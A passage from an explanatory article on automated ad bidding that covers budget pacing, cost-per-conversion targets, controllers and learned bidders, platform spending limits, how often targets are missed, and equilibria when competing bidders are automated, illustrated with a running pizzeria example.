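Most advertising experiments compare people who could see an ad with people who could not. Waisman and Gordon (2023), in *Multi-cell experiments for marginal treatment effect estimation of digital ads*, explain that this helps an advertiser decide whether to advertise, but not how much to spend. They propose dividing the audience into several groups with different budgets per person, and withholding the ads from some people in each group. They had no data from a real experiment of this kind, but in simulations based on a Facebook experiment, the method nearly eliminated the profit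 lost by spending the wrong amount.

Rooijmans, in *test your PROFIT curve*, suggests a simpler test that a single advertiser can run. The advertiser splits a campaign in two, sets targets 20% apart, and compares profits after at least 14 days and 60 conversions in total. The advertiser then changes the less profitable target and repeats the test. With about 30 conversions in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more conversions about half the time, so a small campaign would need to run the test for much longer.

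### Why advertisers use average targets anyway

Mehta and Perlroth mention that one common explanation for target CPA's popularity is that a target takes little effort to set and check. A target also makes planning easier. A pizzeria that wants 200 new customers at $10 each can set aside $2,000, but if it bids $12 per order instead, it knows only that they will cost at most $2,400.

The expensive orders may also be worth buying. If new customers come back, an order that earns $12 today might be worth $25 over a year, which would make the 60 orders at $20 profitable. In the four-tier example, a $10 target gives the highest profit for any order value between $20 and $30. Even if an order is worth only $12, a pizzeria that wants to grow may accept losing $480 on the last 60 orders, or $8 for each extra customer.

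## How bidders keep to budget and target during the day

In the examples so far, the pizzeria's bidder had the price of every order before the day began. A real bidder has to choose its multiplier before most of the day's auctions happen, and its conversion counts arrive late. It therefore starts with a multiplier estimated from past data and corrects it during the day. Advertising platforms call this pacing.

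### One turn of the loop

Suppose the pizzeria has a target of $10 per order and its multiplier is currently 2.5. For a search where the software predicts a 5% chance of an order, it bids $1.25 a click. Over ten minutes it wins 80 such clicks for $40. Those clicks should lead to four orders at $10 each, which is on target. The software also compares the $40 with what the budget allows for ten minutes. It then raises, lowers or keeps the multiplier for the next ten minutes.

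By then, perhaps only one of the four orders has arrived. A bidder that relied on reported orders would calculate a cost of $40 per order and cut its bids sharply. *LDACP* (2024), a paper on predicting late conversions, reports delays on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that adjusts bids about every ten minutes. In app campaigns, half of the conversions came at least 46 minutes after the ad appeared, and the slowest tenth took 46 hours or more. In live-stream campaigns, the slowest tenth took about three days or more. Counting only the reported orders makes the bidder too cautious, especially when a campaign is new.

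The bidder can count predicted conversions until the real ones arrive, but errors in the predictions affect the actual cost per conversion. If the predictions are 20% too high, a campaign that spends $10 per predicted conversion spends $12 per actual conversion.

### Lower bids or fewer auctions

If the pizzeria has only $600 to spend and keeps bidding $25 per order, with orders spread evenly over 24 hours, it will run out of money and its ads will stop just before seven in the morning. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes two ways to make the budget last. The bidder can lower its bids, or it can keep them the same and enter only some of the auctions, which is called throttling.

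A throttled bidder adjusts the share of auctions it enters. If it spent $30 in the last hour by entering 40% of them, it enters about 33% to spend $25 in the next hour with the same traffic.

Both methods spend the $600, but lowering the bid wins twice as many orders. At the old bid of $25, the pizzeria would win 210 orders for $2,100 if it entered every auction. If it keeps that bid but enters only two sevenths of the auctions, chosen at random, it spends $600 on 60 orders, an average of $10 each. If it instead lowers its bid to $10, it gets 120 orders at an average of $5 each, as in the earlier example.

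The throttled campaign meets its target exactly, so its report doesn't show that the same money could have bought twice as many orders. A bidder could also end up with 60 orders by treating the target as a level to hold rather than a ceiling, which is how *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) defines target CPA. It could then get more orders only by spending more.

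### Correcting the shadow prices after every auction

Online dual descent starts with guesses at the shadow prices of the budget and the target and adjusts them slightly after each auction. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022) gives a version for a bidder with both a budget and a target.

They measure value in dollars at the target price, so with a $10 target, a click with a 5% chance of an order has a value v of $0.50. Let λ be the shadow price of the target and μ that of the budget, both in these units. Let p be the payment in the current auction, N the number of auctions in the day, and ρ the budget divided by N. In each auction, the bidder does the following:

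1. It bids v × (1 + λ) / (λ + μ), or zero if the budget has almost run out.
2. It multiplies λ by exp(−sT × (value won − p)).
3. It adds sB × (p − ρ) to μ, or sets μ to zero if the result would be negative.

The step sizes sT and sB are both of order 1/√N. The bidder starts with λ at 1 and μ at 0, so its first bid is twice the target.

Suppose there are 10,000 auctions, sT is 0.01, λ is 2/3 and μ is zero, which makes the multiplier 2.5. The bidder wins a click worth $0.50 for $0.90, which is $0.40 more than the target allows. It raises λ by 0.4%, and the multiplier falls to about 2.494. One expensive click hardly matters, but a long run of them would bring the bid down towards the target. The budget's shadow price works in a similar way, rising when the bidder pays more than ρ and falling when it pays less. (Aggarwal and colleagues print the budget update with the opposite sign, which would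 raise bids after overspending.)

Feng and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected shortfall in value compared with a bidder that knows every auction in advance. They prove that over N auctions the regret is at most of order √N and the bidder never exceeds its budget. The bidder can spend more than the target allows, but the excess is at most of order √N × log N. Per auction, both the regret and the excess shrink as N grows.

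The guarantee about the target is weak for small campaigns. For a bidder with only a target, Feng and colleagues prove that the overspend across N auctions is at most 2 × √N × log N. If no auction can cost more than $1, this limit is about $1,840 for 10,000 auctions, or 18 cents per auction. For a million auctions, it is about $27,600, or less than 3 cents per auction. These are worst cases, and a typical overspend could be much smaller.

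A cautious version never exceeds the target. It begins by bidding exactly the target, so it can only save money, and switches to the normal method once its savings cover the most that method could overspend. Its regret is slightly larger, of order √N × log N. Feng and colleagues suggest spreading these saving periods through the day, which would probably work better in practice, but they have no proof for that version.

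All these results assume truthful auctions, with values and prices drawn at random from the same distribution all day. A fixed distribution doesn't fit pizza searches well, for example, because those at noon differ from those at four in the morning. Aggarwal and colleagues report that if prices can change arbitrarily, an algorithm generally cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result. The proofs also treat a click's predicted value as its actual value, so they don't cover late conversions or inaccurate predictions.

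### Feedback controllers

An older approach uses a controller to correct errors without solving the bidding problem. With a $600 budget spread evenly over 24 hours, the plan is $25 an hour. If the campaign spends $30 in an hour, the error is 1 − 30/25, or −20%, and the controller lowers the bid.

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller calculates the correction as a weighted sum of the latest error, the total of all errors so far and the change since the previous error. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the only errors so far are −10% and then −20%. The three terms are −10%, −3% and −0.5%, so the correction is −13.5%. Balseiro and colleagues note that dual methods include PID controllers as a special case.

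The main difficulty is choosing how strongly to react to an error. In *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025) tested several versions of a new controller in live auctions at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The controller takes larger steps when the error is larger. They tested it on ads with small budgets and large audiences, for which a slight change in the bid causes a large change in spending. The table compares each version with Snap's existing controller.

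| Version | Error against the spending plan | Volatility of the multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger steps for larger errors | +88% | +133% |
| Same, with observed spend averaged over 20 updates | +173% | +210% |
| Same, with the multiplier averaged over 10 updates | +70% | −3% |
| Same, with gentler steps | −13% | −54% |

The first version overreacted, so spending surged above the plan and then collapsed. Averaging the observed spend was meant to reduce these swings, but it made them worse because the controller was then acting on outdated information. Late conversion reports should cause the same problem for a controller that follows a cost target. The gentler steps worked best, but the figures in the table are for ads whose spending had already settled. While spending was still building up, the same controller severely underspent and took nearly half a day to reach a steady level.

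### Planning the rest of the day

Feedback controllers react to errors after they occur. Model-predictive control instead estimates how spending and conversions will respond to each possible bid, plans the rest of the day and carries out only the first few minutes of the plan. It then plans again with the latest figures.

*A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Suppose the pizzeria has $360 left and expects 10% of the remaining auctions in the next interval, so it plans to spend $36. In recent intervals, a bid of $8 led to $30 of spending and a bid of $10 led to $40, so the software bids $9.20. If a higher bid came with lower spending, the software averages the two results so that its estimate of spending never falls as the bid rises.

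With a cost cap, the software also updates the average it can afford:

allowed cost per conversion = budget left / (total budget / cap − conversions so far)

Suppose the pizzeria has a budget of $2,100 and a cap of $10 per order, so it needs 210 orders if it spends everything. After 150 orders for $900, it has $1,200 left and needs 60 more, so the allowed cost is $20 each. The software picks the highest bid that keeps within both the planned spend and the allowed cost. This formula fails when the budget is the tighter limit. With a budget of $600 and the same cap, the pizzeria needs only 60 orders, and after the sixty-first the allowed cost becomes negative. The software should then ignore the cap, because the campaign can no longer exceed it.

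Chen and colleagues compared the method with PID control and dual descent in simulated video campaigns that had only a budget. Its cost per view was within 0.1% of what the best fixed bid would have achieved, while the cost per view was about 3% above that level with PID control and 8% above it with dual descent. The simulation drew values and prices from the same distributions throughout the day, which makes planning easier. Chen and colleagues also report significant improvements in a seven-day live test on tens of thousands of TikTok campaigns, but give no figures.

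The method was designed for brand ads, where the platform learns within seconds whether somebody watched a video. Its designers warn that it would be hard to extend to sales, which are rarer and arrive later. A few intervals with one or two sales each give little information about how sales depend on the bid.

### One multiplier for each limit

Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, use a neural network to predict three things about the rest of the day from the campaign's history: the number of auctions, and how spending and conversions per auction depend on the multiplier. The bidder then solves two equations, one for each limit:

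- The budget multiplier makes predicted remaining spend equal to the budget left.
- The target multiplier makes predicted remaining spend, minus the target times predicted remaining conversions, equal to the amount saved so far.

The amount saved so far is the target times the conversions already bought, minus what they cost. The rule is then

**multiplier = the smaller of the budget multiplier and the target multiplier**

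At the start of the day, the pizzeria with a $600 budget has a budget multiplier of 1 and a target multiplier between 2 and 3. It uses the lower one and bids $10.

Yang and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best single multiplier for the rest of the day if raising the multiplier always increases spending and never reduces conversions, and if both equations have solutions. If the campaign cannot spend its budget even at the highest multiplier, the bidder ignores the budget equation.

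Guaranteeing that the target equation has only one solution also requires the last conversion bought to cost more than the target. In a second-price auction, that conversion costs as much as the bid, so the condition holds whenever the bid is above the target. The condition held for about 98% of the 4,032 predictions that Yang and colleagues checked. In the other cases, their software uses the lowest solution.

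The proof takes the predictions as given, and the possible overspend grows in proportion to their errors. Replanning every few minutes largely corrects errors in the traffic forecast, but not consistent errors in predicting what each bid will buy.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on AuctionNet, a simulated ad market from Alibaba in which 48 bidders compete. A bidder's score is the value it wins, reduced if its average cost exceeds the target. Their method scored 7.8% higher than the best alternative. When they changed the market by raising rivals' budgets or tightening the target, its violation rate rose from 6.5% to 9.8%, while that of a feedback-style controller rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. They report no live test.

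### Separate controllers for budget and target

Platforms offered budget pacing long before cost targets, so separate teams or companies may run the budget controller and the target controller. Balseiro and colleagues compared three ways of connecting them. A joint controller puts both shadow prices into one formula. In a parallel design, each controller calculates its own multiplier, and the bidder uses the smaller one. In a sequential design, the target controller sets a bid and the budget controller then scales it again.

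The joint and parallel designs have nearly the same guarantees, with regret and overspending of order √N, apart from a logarithmic factor. The sequential design can miss the target or lose value by an amount proportional to N, so the shortfall doesn't shrink relative to the size of the campaign.

Their formulas suggest that this happens because the campaign spends less than its budget when the target is the tighter limit, so the budget controller keeps scaling up the bid. The target controller can reduce its own multiplier only to 1, so it cannot cancel the increase.

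Balseiro and colleagues also simulated 10,000 campaigns based on real auction data. The joint controller kept 62% of campaigns within their targets, compared with 49% for the parallel design and 11% for the sequential design. Allowing a 10% overshoot raises these figures to 75%, 72% and 18%. The sequential design won 44% more value in total than a benchmark that respected both limits, but it did so by breaking the targets. The simulation counted predicted conversions, so these differences come from the controllers, not from prediction errors. A platform that cannot merge its two controllers loses little by running them in parallel.

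### Learning to bid from past campaigns

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which multiplier to choose in each situation, such as half the budget left with a third of the day to go. It receives a reward for conversions and usually a penalty for breaking the limits. Learning in live auctions is risky because a bad experiment can use up a day's budget within minutes, so developers often train these systems on records of past campaigns, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The system must then estimate the results of bids that nobody tried, and some methods are designed to give unfamiliar bids low estimates.

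According to *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), these estimates are often inaccurate when campaigns are long and conversions are rare. This led researchers to sequence models, which work more like the language models behind chatbots. A Decision Transformer takes a campaign's history as a sequence of situations, bids and results, together with the total value still to be gained, and generates the next multiplier. The platform sets this total high and lets the model continue the sequence. Other systems use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to produce a plan for the whole day.

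A request for value alone doesn't specify how much the model may spend, so *PRO-Bid* adds the remaining money to the request and updates both after each step. For the pizzeria with $600 and a $10 target, it would start with 60 orders and $600. If orders cost more than $10 each, less money is left for each order still needed, and the model should bid more cautiously. The starting request is half the 120 orders that the $600 could buy, but further training pushes the model towards bids that it predicts will do better than those in the records.

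On AuctionNet, a standard Decision Transformer exceeded its target in 46% of test campaigns, *PRO-Bid* in 23%, and a diffusion model in 73%, so newer methods do not always keep to targets better. In a seven-day live test at Alibaba, *PRO-Bid* increased the value of goods sold by 7.1% and the rate of compliance with advertisers' limits by 6.2% compared with a reinforcement learning system. Both figures are relative changes, and Alibaba did not publish the compliance rate itself.

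### A live test at Kuaishou

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *HOBA*, give fuller figures for a system at Kuaishou that combines most of these methods. Once an hour, a language model reads a summary of the campaign and sets limits for the bidder, including a minimum and maximum bid. Every two minutes, a reinforcement learning system chooses among several bidding programs, including a PID controller, a model-predictive controller, two offline reinforcement learning systems and a Decision Transformer. The chosen program then bids within the limits, and another rule typically stops bids from changing by more than 20% at a time. The system that chooses the program can therefore experiment with that choice but not directly with bids.

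The main test ran from 8 to 14 December 2025 and covered 4,982 campaigns. The comparison system was a Decision Transformer with hand-written rules that Kuaishou had refined for more than three years.

| Measure | Existing system | HOBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns within their cost target, weighted by spend | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Conversion value | $18.5 million | $20.0 million |
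| Conversion value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |

Roughly half of the 8.1% gain in conversion value came from spending more of the budgets, and the rest from getting more value for each dollar. The first measure gives more weight to campaigns that spend more, so it is weak evidence about small ones.

In tests on AuctionNet, switching between bidding programs contributed more to the score than the language model did. Using a single program lowered the score by 10.7%, while removing the language model lowered it by 7.1% and replacing it with a small neural network lowered it by 4.8%.

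Kuaishou extended HOBA to all its ads on 15 December 2025. HOBA did worse than the old system on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, about 2.8% of the total, because they provide too little data to choose between the programs. For those campaigns, the software uses a cautious Decision Transformer instead.

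## How often budgets and targets are missed

An autobidder handles the budget and the target in much the same way, with a shadow price or a multiplier for each. However, platforms guarantee that a campaign will not cost more than its budget over a week or a month, and absorb any excess, while they promise only to aim for the target.

### Budgets

Under the rules in Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can spend up to twice their average daily budget in a day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month (30.4 is the average number of days in a month). With a daily budget of $200, the pizzeria could therefore pay $400 on a busy Friday, but no more than $6,080 over the month. Advertisers cannot opt out of this variation, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*.

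Campaigns occasionally exceed even these limits. Google's *Overdelivery on your insertion order budget*, written for advertisers who buy through standing orders, says this happens mainly because the system records some costs late, so a campaign that is spending fast can continue after its budget has run out. If the pizzeria's clicks on that Friday cost $430, Google bills $400 and covers the other $30.

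The monthly limit is less firm if the advertiser changes its budget partway through the month, because Google then sets a new limit equal to the amount already spent plus the new daily budget times the number of days left. Suppose the pizzeria spends $400 a day for the first ten days of a 30-day month. If it leaves its daily budget at $200, it can spend at most $2,080 more. If it cuts the budget to $190, it can spend $3,800 over the remaining 20 days, for a total of $7,800. The 5% cut raises the most it could pay that month by 28%. Ten days in a row at double the budget is an extreme case, but a budget change has the same effect on a smaller scale whenever a campaign is ahead of its budget.

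On June 1, 2026, Google changed how campaigns spend if they run only on certain days of the week. A campaign with a budget of $100 a day that ran on 20 days of the month used to aim for $2,000. It now aims for $3,040, as if it ran every day. A campaign that runs on only 10 days can't spend more than $2,000, because of a daily limit of $200, but that is still twice its old target. The change doesn't affect campaigns that only switch off for certain hours of the day. In February, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026) had quoted an email from Google with an earlier start date of March 1.

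If the pizzeria advertises on the 22 weekdays of a month, its $200 daily budget used to mean spending $4,400 and now means $6,080, or 38% more. To keep its old spending, it has to lower the daily budget to about $145. Google says the change makes monthly spending more predictable, and it probably does for an advertiser who plans by the month. But an advertiser who leaves the budget unchanged may pay more, and the extra money brings fewer orders per dollar. If prices are evenly spread and the budget is the tighter limit, spending 38% more over the same days brings only about 18% more orders.

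Meta lets a day's spending exceed the daily budget by up to 75%, compared with 25% before, but limits a week's spending to seven times the daily budget, according to a Meta notice quoted in Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility*. The limits are higher for advertisers who let groups of ads in a campaign share up to 20% of their budgets. Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* gives the example of a group with a budget of $10 a day, which can spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week. OpenAI's *Daily budgets* sets out similar rules for ChatGPT Ads. The table shows the limits for a daily budget of $200 without sharing.

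| Platform | Most in one day | Most over a longer period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, most campaigns | $400 | $6,080 a month |
| Meta | $350 | $1,400 a week |
| ChatGPT Ads | $400 | $1,400 a week |

For a business short of cash, the longer period matters more than the daily limit. On Google, the pizzeria could spend a month's budget in just over 15 days.

### Who pays when a campaign misses its target

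Google promises only to try for a cost equal to the target, and its *Troubleshoot performance fluctuations and changes in Search campaigns* describes the goal as a cost at or below the target. Meta's *Bid Strategy* warns developers that adherence to a cost cap "is not guaranteed", but Meta does promise not to bid above a bid cap. This difference is reasonable because a platform controls its own bids and can stop showing an ad, but it can't make people buy what is advertised.

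The advertiser normally bears the cost of a missed target. If the pizzeria spends $200 on clicks and gets 15 orders instead of 20, each order costs $13.33 and the pizzeria still owes $200.

Google's *Use pay for conversions in Display campaigns* describes an exception for some display campaigns. The bidding software is the same, but the advertiser pays the target CPA for each conversion and nothing for clicks. The pizzeria would pay $150 for its 15 orders, whatever the clicks would otherwise have cost. It would pay $250 if the same clicks brought 25 orders, so it gives up the chance of a lower cost per order in exchange for protection against a higher one.

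Most of the advertisers who need this option cannot use it. An account must have had more than 100 conversions in the last 30 days, and 90% of its conversions must come within a week of the click. The target must be below $200, and Google may also refuse an account for reasons it does not disclose. Spending is also less even, and a campaign that pays for conversions can spend more than twice its daily budget in one day, although the monthly limit still applies.

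TikTok compensates some advertisers after a miss. Under *Smart+ Bid Protection (Learning Phase)*, new campaigns that use its automated Smart+ product can get back part of the excess cost as ad credits, at TikTok's discretion. TikTok says the offer is partly meant to discourage advertisers from changing their campaigns too often while the software is learning. *About Smart+ Bid Protection (Full Cycle) for Sales* describes protection beyond the learning phase, which covers days when the cost is more than 1.2 times the cost cap, provided the group of ads gets at least five conversions a day. If the pizzeria had a $10 cap and spent $100 in a day on two orders, its cost per order would be five times the cap, but it would not qualify because it had too few orders.

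Google has tested something similar for Demand Gen, a campaign type that includes YouTube. Adegbola reports in *YouTube tests retroactive cost cuts for underperforming Demand Gen campaigns* that Google may retroactively lower a new campaign's costs if it gets fewer conversions than Google predicted. The adjustments begin within five days of launch and can continue for up to three weeks, but Google doesn't guarantee them. Advertisers see only the final cost, without a separate credit, so they can't tell how large the original miss was.

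### Why campaigns miss

The simplest cause is a wrong prediction of how many clicks will lead to sales. Such errors can raise costs even when they average out to zero, because the bidder wins more of the clicks that it overrates. Suppose every click on the pizzeria's ad has a 5% chance of leading to an order, but the software predicts 4% for half of the clicks and 6% for the other half. With a $10 target and a multiplier of 2.5, it bids $1.00 for each click in the first half and $1.50 for each click in the second. If the price is $1.25 per click, it wins only the clicks it overrates. The predicted cost per order is $20.83, but the actual cost is $25.

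Errors in forecasting the rest of the campaign can also make misses more frequent. In the simulated market AuctionNet, adding random errors of up to 10% to *PRO-Bid*'s forecasts of future cost and value raised its miss rate from 23% to 27%.

Late conversions can make a campaign look as if it has missed its target when it hasn't. If the pizzeria spends $200 on Monday and 12 of the 20 orders have arrived by Tuesday, its report shows a cost of $16.67 per order. The figure falls to $10 as the other eight come in, since Google counts each one on the day of the click.

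The average cost per conversion is unreliable when there are few conversions, even if the software predicts perfectly. Suppose the pizzeria spends $300 and expects 30 orders, at $10 each. If customers decide independently, it will pay more than $12 per order about one time in six by chance. At the same expected cost per order, the probability is about one in three with 10 expected orders and about one in twenty with 100. Google advises advertisers to judge a target over a period with at least 30 conversions. That is a sensible minimum, but a 20% miss over 30 conversions is still weak evidence that anything is wrong.

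Competition can change faster than the software adjusts. In the four-tier example, the pizzeria bids $25 and wins 210 orders at an average of $10 each. If rivals raise the price of the cheapest 100 orders from $4 to $7, the same bid still wins 210 orders, but their average cost rises to $11.43. By the time the software detects the change and lowers its bid, it has already overspent.

Advertisers also cause apparent misses by changing their targets. If the pizzeria lowers its target from $12 to $9 halfway through the month and averages $10.30, the campaign seems to have missed the $9 target by 14%, although the software was bidding toward $12 for half of the month. Google therefore reports an "average target CPA", which weights each target by the traffic it applied to. If traffic was the same in both halves, the average target is $10.50, and the campaign's average cost was slightly below it.

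The average target also includes any adjustments for devices and for groups of ads. A pizzeria with a $10 target and a +40% adjustment for phones has an average target of $12 if half its traffic comes from phones. Google recommends comparing the actual cost with this average instead of the target in the settings. This is the right way to judge the software but not the campaign, because a pizzeria that can afford only $10 per order still loses money at $12.

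Google's list of reasons for changes in performance also includes ad quality, narrow targeting, policy reviews and limited budgets. A campaign can also miss its target by beating it, when its budget runs out first. In August 2026, Google changed how it treats such campaigns, but its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says that campaigns with enough budget will behave as before.

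### Measured miss rates

A bidder that aims exactly for its target will exceed it about half the time, because chance is as likely to raise the cost as to lower it. With about 30 expected orders, the pizzeria's bidder would have to aim for about $7.70 to exceed a $10 target only one time in ten. The miss rate therefore depends on the bidder's margin as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

This helps to explain the results on AuctionNet. The table shows five of the nine bidding methods that *PRO-Bid* compares.

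| Method | Campaigns over target | Average cost as a share of target | Conversions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *PRO-Bid* | 23% | 86% | 390 |
| Implicit Q-learning (offline reinforcement learning) | 29% | 87% | 329 |
| Standard Decision Transformer | 46% | 100% | 367 |
| GAVE (Decision Transformer with a learned value estimate) | 48% | 104% | 400 |
| DiffBid (diffusion model) | 73% | 143% | 298 |

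The standard Decision Transformer's average cost was almost exactly on target, but it exceeded the target in nearly half of its campaigns. PRO-Bid averaged 14% below target and still exceeded it in almost a quarter. GAVE won the most conversions but exceeded its target about twice as often as PRO-Bid. DiffBid missed its target and had the highest costs and the fewest conversions.

On a version of AuctionNet with fewer conversions, all nine methods had lower average costs relative to their targets, and seven of them also missed their targets less often, even though results are noisier when conversions are rare. The methods probably bid more cautiously on this version, which left a larger margin for error.

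AuctionNet comes from a 2024 bidding competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and the competition's scoring rule allows some misses. If a bidder exceeds its target, its score is the value it won multiplied by the square of the ratio of target to actual cost, so a 10% overshoot reduces the score by about 17%. Software tuned for this score should overshoot slightly whenever doing so brings enough extra conversions.

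Miss rates also depend heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues report that a Decision Transformer exceeded its target 10.8% of the time on AuctionNet, compared with 46% in the other paper. They used different test periods from that paper and set the model to aim for the most value achievable within the target. The rates are therefore useful for comparing methods within one paper, but not for estimating how often real campaigns miss their targets.

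Misses also become more common when the market changes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Decision Transformer, which had learned from records of the old market, was affected most. Its miss rate rose from 10.8% to 28.7% when they raised rivals' budgets by 10% or cut the target by 20%. They made each change at the start of a campaign, so these results don't show how well bidders perform when a change comes halfway through.

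The best figures from live campaigns still come from Kuaishou, where the new system kept about 93% of campaigns, weighted by spending, within their cost targets. Neither Google nor Meta appears to publish a comparable figure. Advertisers can check their own campaigns, but it is unclear how often these platforms' bidders miss their targets overall.

### Orders that would have come anyway

Even a campaign that meets its target has only kept down the cost of reported conversions. Platforms usually credit a sale to an ad if the customer clicked it, or in some cases only saw it, within a certain number of days before buying. This method, called attribution, doesn't show whether the customer would have bought without the ad. If the pizzeria gets 210 reported orders for $2,100, but 40% of those customers would have ordered anyway, the ads brought in only 126 additional orders, at $16.67 each.

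Some reported conversions are also estimates. When privacy settings prevent a platform from linking a sale to an ad, it may use a statistical model to estimate the missing sales. Including these modelled conversions can make the total more accurate, because leaving them out would undercount sales that followed an ad. But some of the sales they represent might have happened without the ad, and an advertiser can't check modelled conversions one by one.

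A bidder that maximises reported conversions can make the problem worse, because it bids according to how likely a customer is to order, regardless of how much the ad changes that likelihood. For example, a regular customer who searches for the pizzeria by name might have a 30% chance of ordering after clicking the ad and a 28% chance without it, while a new customer has a 5% chance with the ad and a 1% chance without it. With a multiplier of 1 and a $10 target, the software bids $3.00 for the regular's click and $0.50 for the new customer's. If it pays those amounts, it spends $10 per reported order on both types of customer. But each order that would not have happened without the ad costs $150 from regulars and $12.50 from new customers.

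Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found a similar pattern at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. In 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and MSN, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Of the visits the ads had been bringing in, 99.5% came through unpaid search results instead. Reports that credited those visits to the ads had therefore counted people who would have visited eBay anyway.

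In a second experiment, eBay stopped its other search ads in about 30% of US metropolitan areas. The estimated return on these ads was −63%, compared with more than 1,600% in a conventional analysis of past spending and sales that controlled for location and time. A return of −63% means eBay lost about 63 cents of each dollar it spent. The ads did increase purchases by new and infrequent users, but eBay spent most of the money on reaching regular ones. eBay is unusually well known, and a less familiar business would probably gain more from advertising. The study also predates most of today's automated bidding.

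Better statistics may not solve the problem without an experiment. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues compared the results of 15 US Facebook experiments, with about 500 million observations in total, with estimates from methods that do not need a randomly chosen control group. Even with detailed user data, these estimates were often wrong, usually because they were too high.

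Platforms have started to make additional sales easier to measure. In 2025, Google lowered the minimum spending for its experiments on additional conversions to $5,000, so many more advertisers can run them. An advertiser can use the result to correct its target. If an additional order is worth $12 to the pizzeria and an experiment finds that 60% of reported orders are additional, then a reported order is worth $7.20 on average, and a campaign that spends its target of $10 per reported order loses money.

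Even with a corrected target, the software still bids too much for regulars and too little for new customers, because it counts their orders equally. Meta tried to address this in 2025 with its incremental attribution setting, which uses a model to estimate which conversions the ads caused and directs the bidding towards those. If the model is accurate, this is a better goal than reported conversions. However, the pizzeria can no longer check the result by dividing its spending by the orders that followed its ads. It has to trust the platform's estimate of what would have happened without the ads, or run its own experiment.

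## What happens when most bidders in the auction are automated

So far, the pizzeria's bidder has faced prices it could not affect. If its rivals also use autobidders, each bidder's bids set prices for the others, so a change in one advertiser's target can change the bids of all the rest.

### An autobidding equilibrium

In an autobidding equilibrium, every bidder's multiplier is as high as its limits allow, given what the others bid. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, define this equilibrium for second-price auctions in which every advertiser has a target and no budget. Each bidder's average cost must equal its target, unless its multiplier has reached the platform's maximum, in which case its average cost may be lower.

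Suppose two pizzerias, North and South, each have a target of $10 per order, and each half of their town is a separate auction. An ad in the northern half would bring 20 orders to North or 10 to South, and in the southern half the numbers are reversed. If both pizzerias bid $20 per order, North bids $400 in the northern half and South bids $200. North wins, pays South's bid of $200 and gets 20 orders at $10 each. South does the same in the southern half, and neither can win more without exceeding its target.

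The same market has another equilibrium. If South bids $10 per order and North bids $25, North wins both halves for $100 and $200, and gets 30 orders at an average of $10. South gets nothing. To win back its own half, it would have to pay $250 for 20 orders, which is over its target. There is also a mirror-image equilibrium in which South wins everything.

In simulated markets, Li and Tang often found a large gap between an advertiser's best and worst equilibria. Advertisers fairly often won nothing in one equilibrium and a good deal in another, although the gap seemed to shrink as markets grew.

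Ties make it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists. When bids are tied, a tiny increase can win a bidder the whole auction and push it over its target, while a tiny decrease can lose it the auction. Li and Tang give an example of a market that never reaches an equilibrium under any fixed tie-breaking rule. They therefore define equilibrium so that tied bidders can share an auction in whatever proportions satisfy their limits, and they prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

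Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, extend this to pages where one shop can win several places with different products, for both the generalised second-price auction and the VCG auction. Their proof adds a small random amount to every bid, which rules out ties and makes costs change smoothly with the multipliers. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, and they show that one still exists as the random amounts shrink to zero.

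### Why an equilibrium is hard to find

Li and Tang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium in second-price auctions is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have solutions but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A bidder that pays more in some auctions has less to spend in others, so a rise in one multiplier can force another down. This works like a logic gate that inverts its input, and Li and Tang show that a market can contain a circuit of such gates.

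Earlier proofs that equilibria are hard to find rely on markets with many auctions. In October 2026, *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* showed that finding an equilibrium can be just as hard in a single generalised second-price auction if advertisers enter several products each. This holds even for very loose approximations, in which bidders may leave most of their permitted spending unused. It still holds when every product appears and all places on the page are equally good, so the difficulty comes entirely from the prices.

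*GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how these prices depend on the whole ranking. One advertiser's two products, with bids of $10 and $8, take the only two places on a page. An advertiser's own products cannot set each other's prices, so it pays $7 a click for each, the bid of a second advertiser whose product is not shown. If the second advertiser lowers its bid to $5, a third advertiser's $6 bid sets both prices instead.

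Huang and colleagues also prove that a computer can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time if either the number of advertisers or the number of places is fixed. But with three advertisers, their bound on the running time grows at least as fast as the 27th power of the number of products, so the result is more useful for understanding what makes the problem hard than for running a market.

Real bidders adjust their multipliers during the day rather than computing an equilibrium, and the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues reports that the multipliers may never settle, even under simple adjustment rules. Two bidders can end up in either of two stable states, depending on their starting multipliers, and three can cycle forever.

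### How half of the value can disappear

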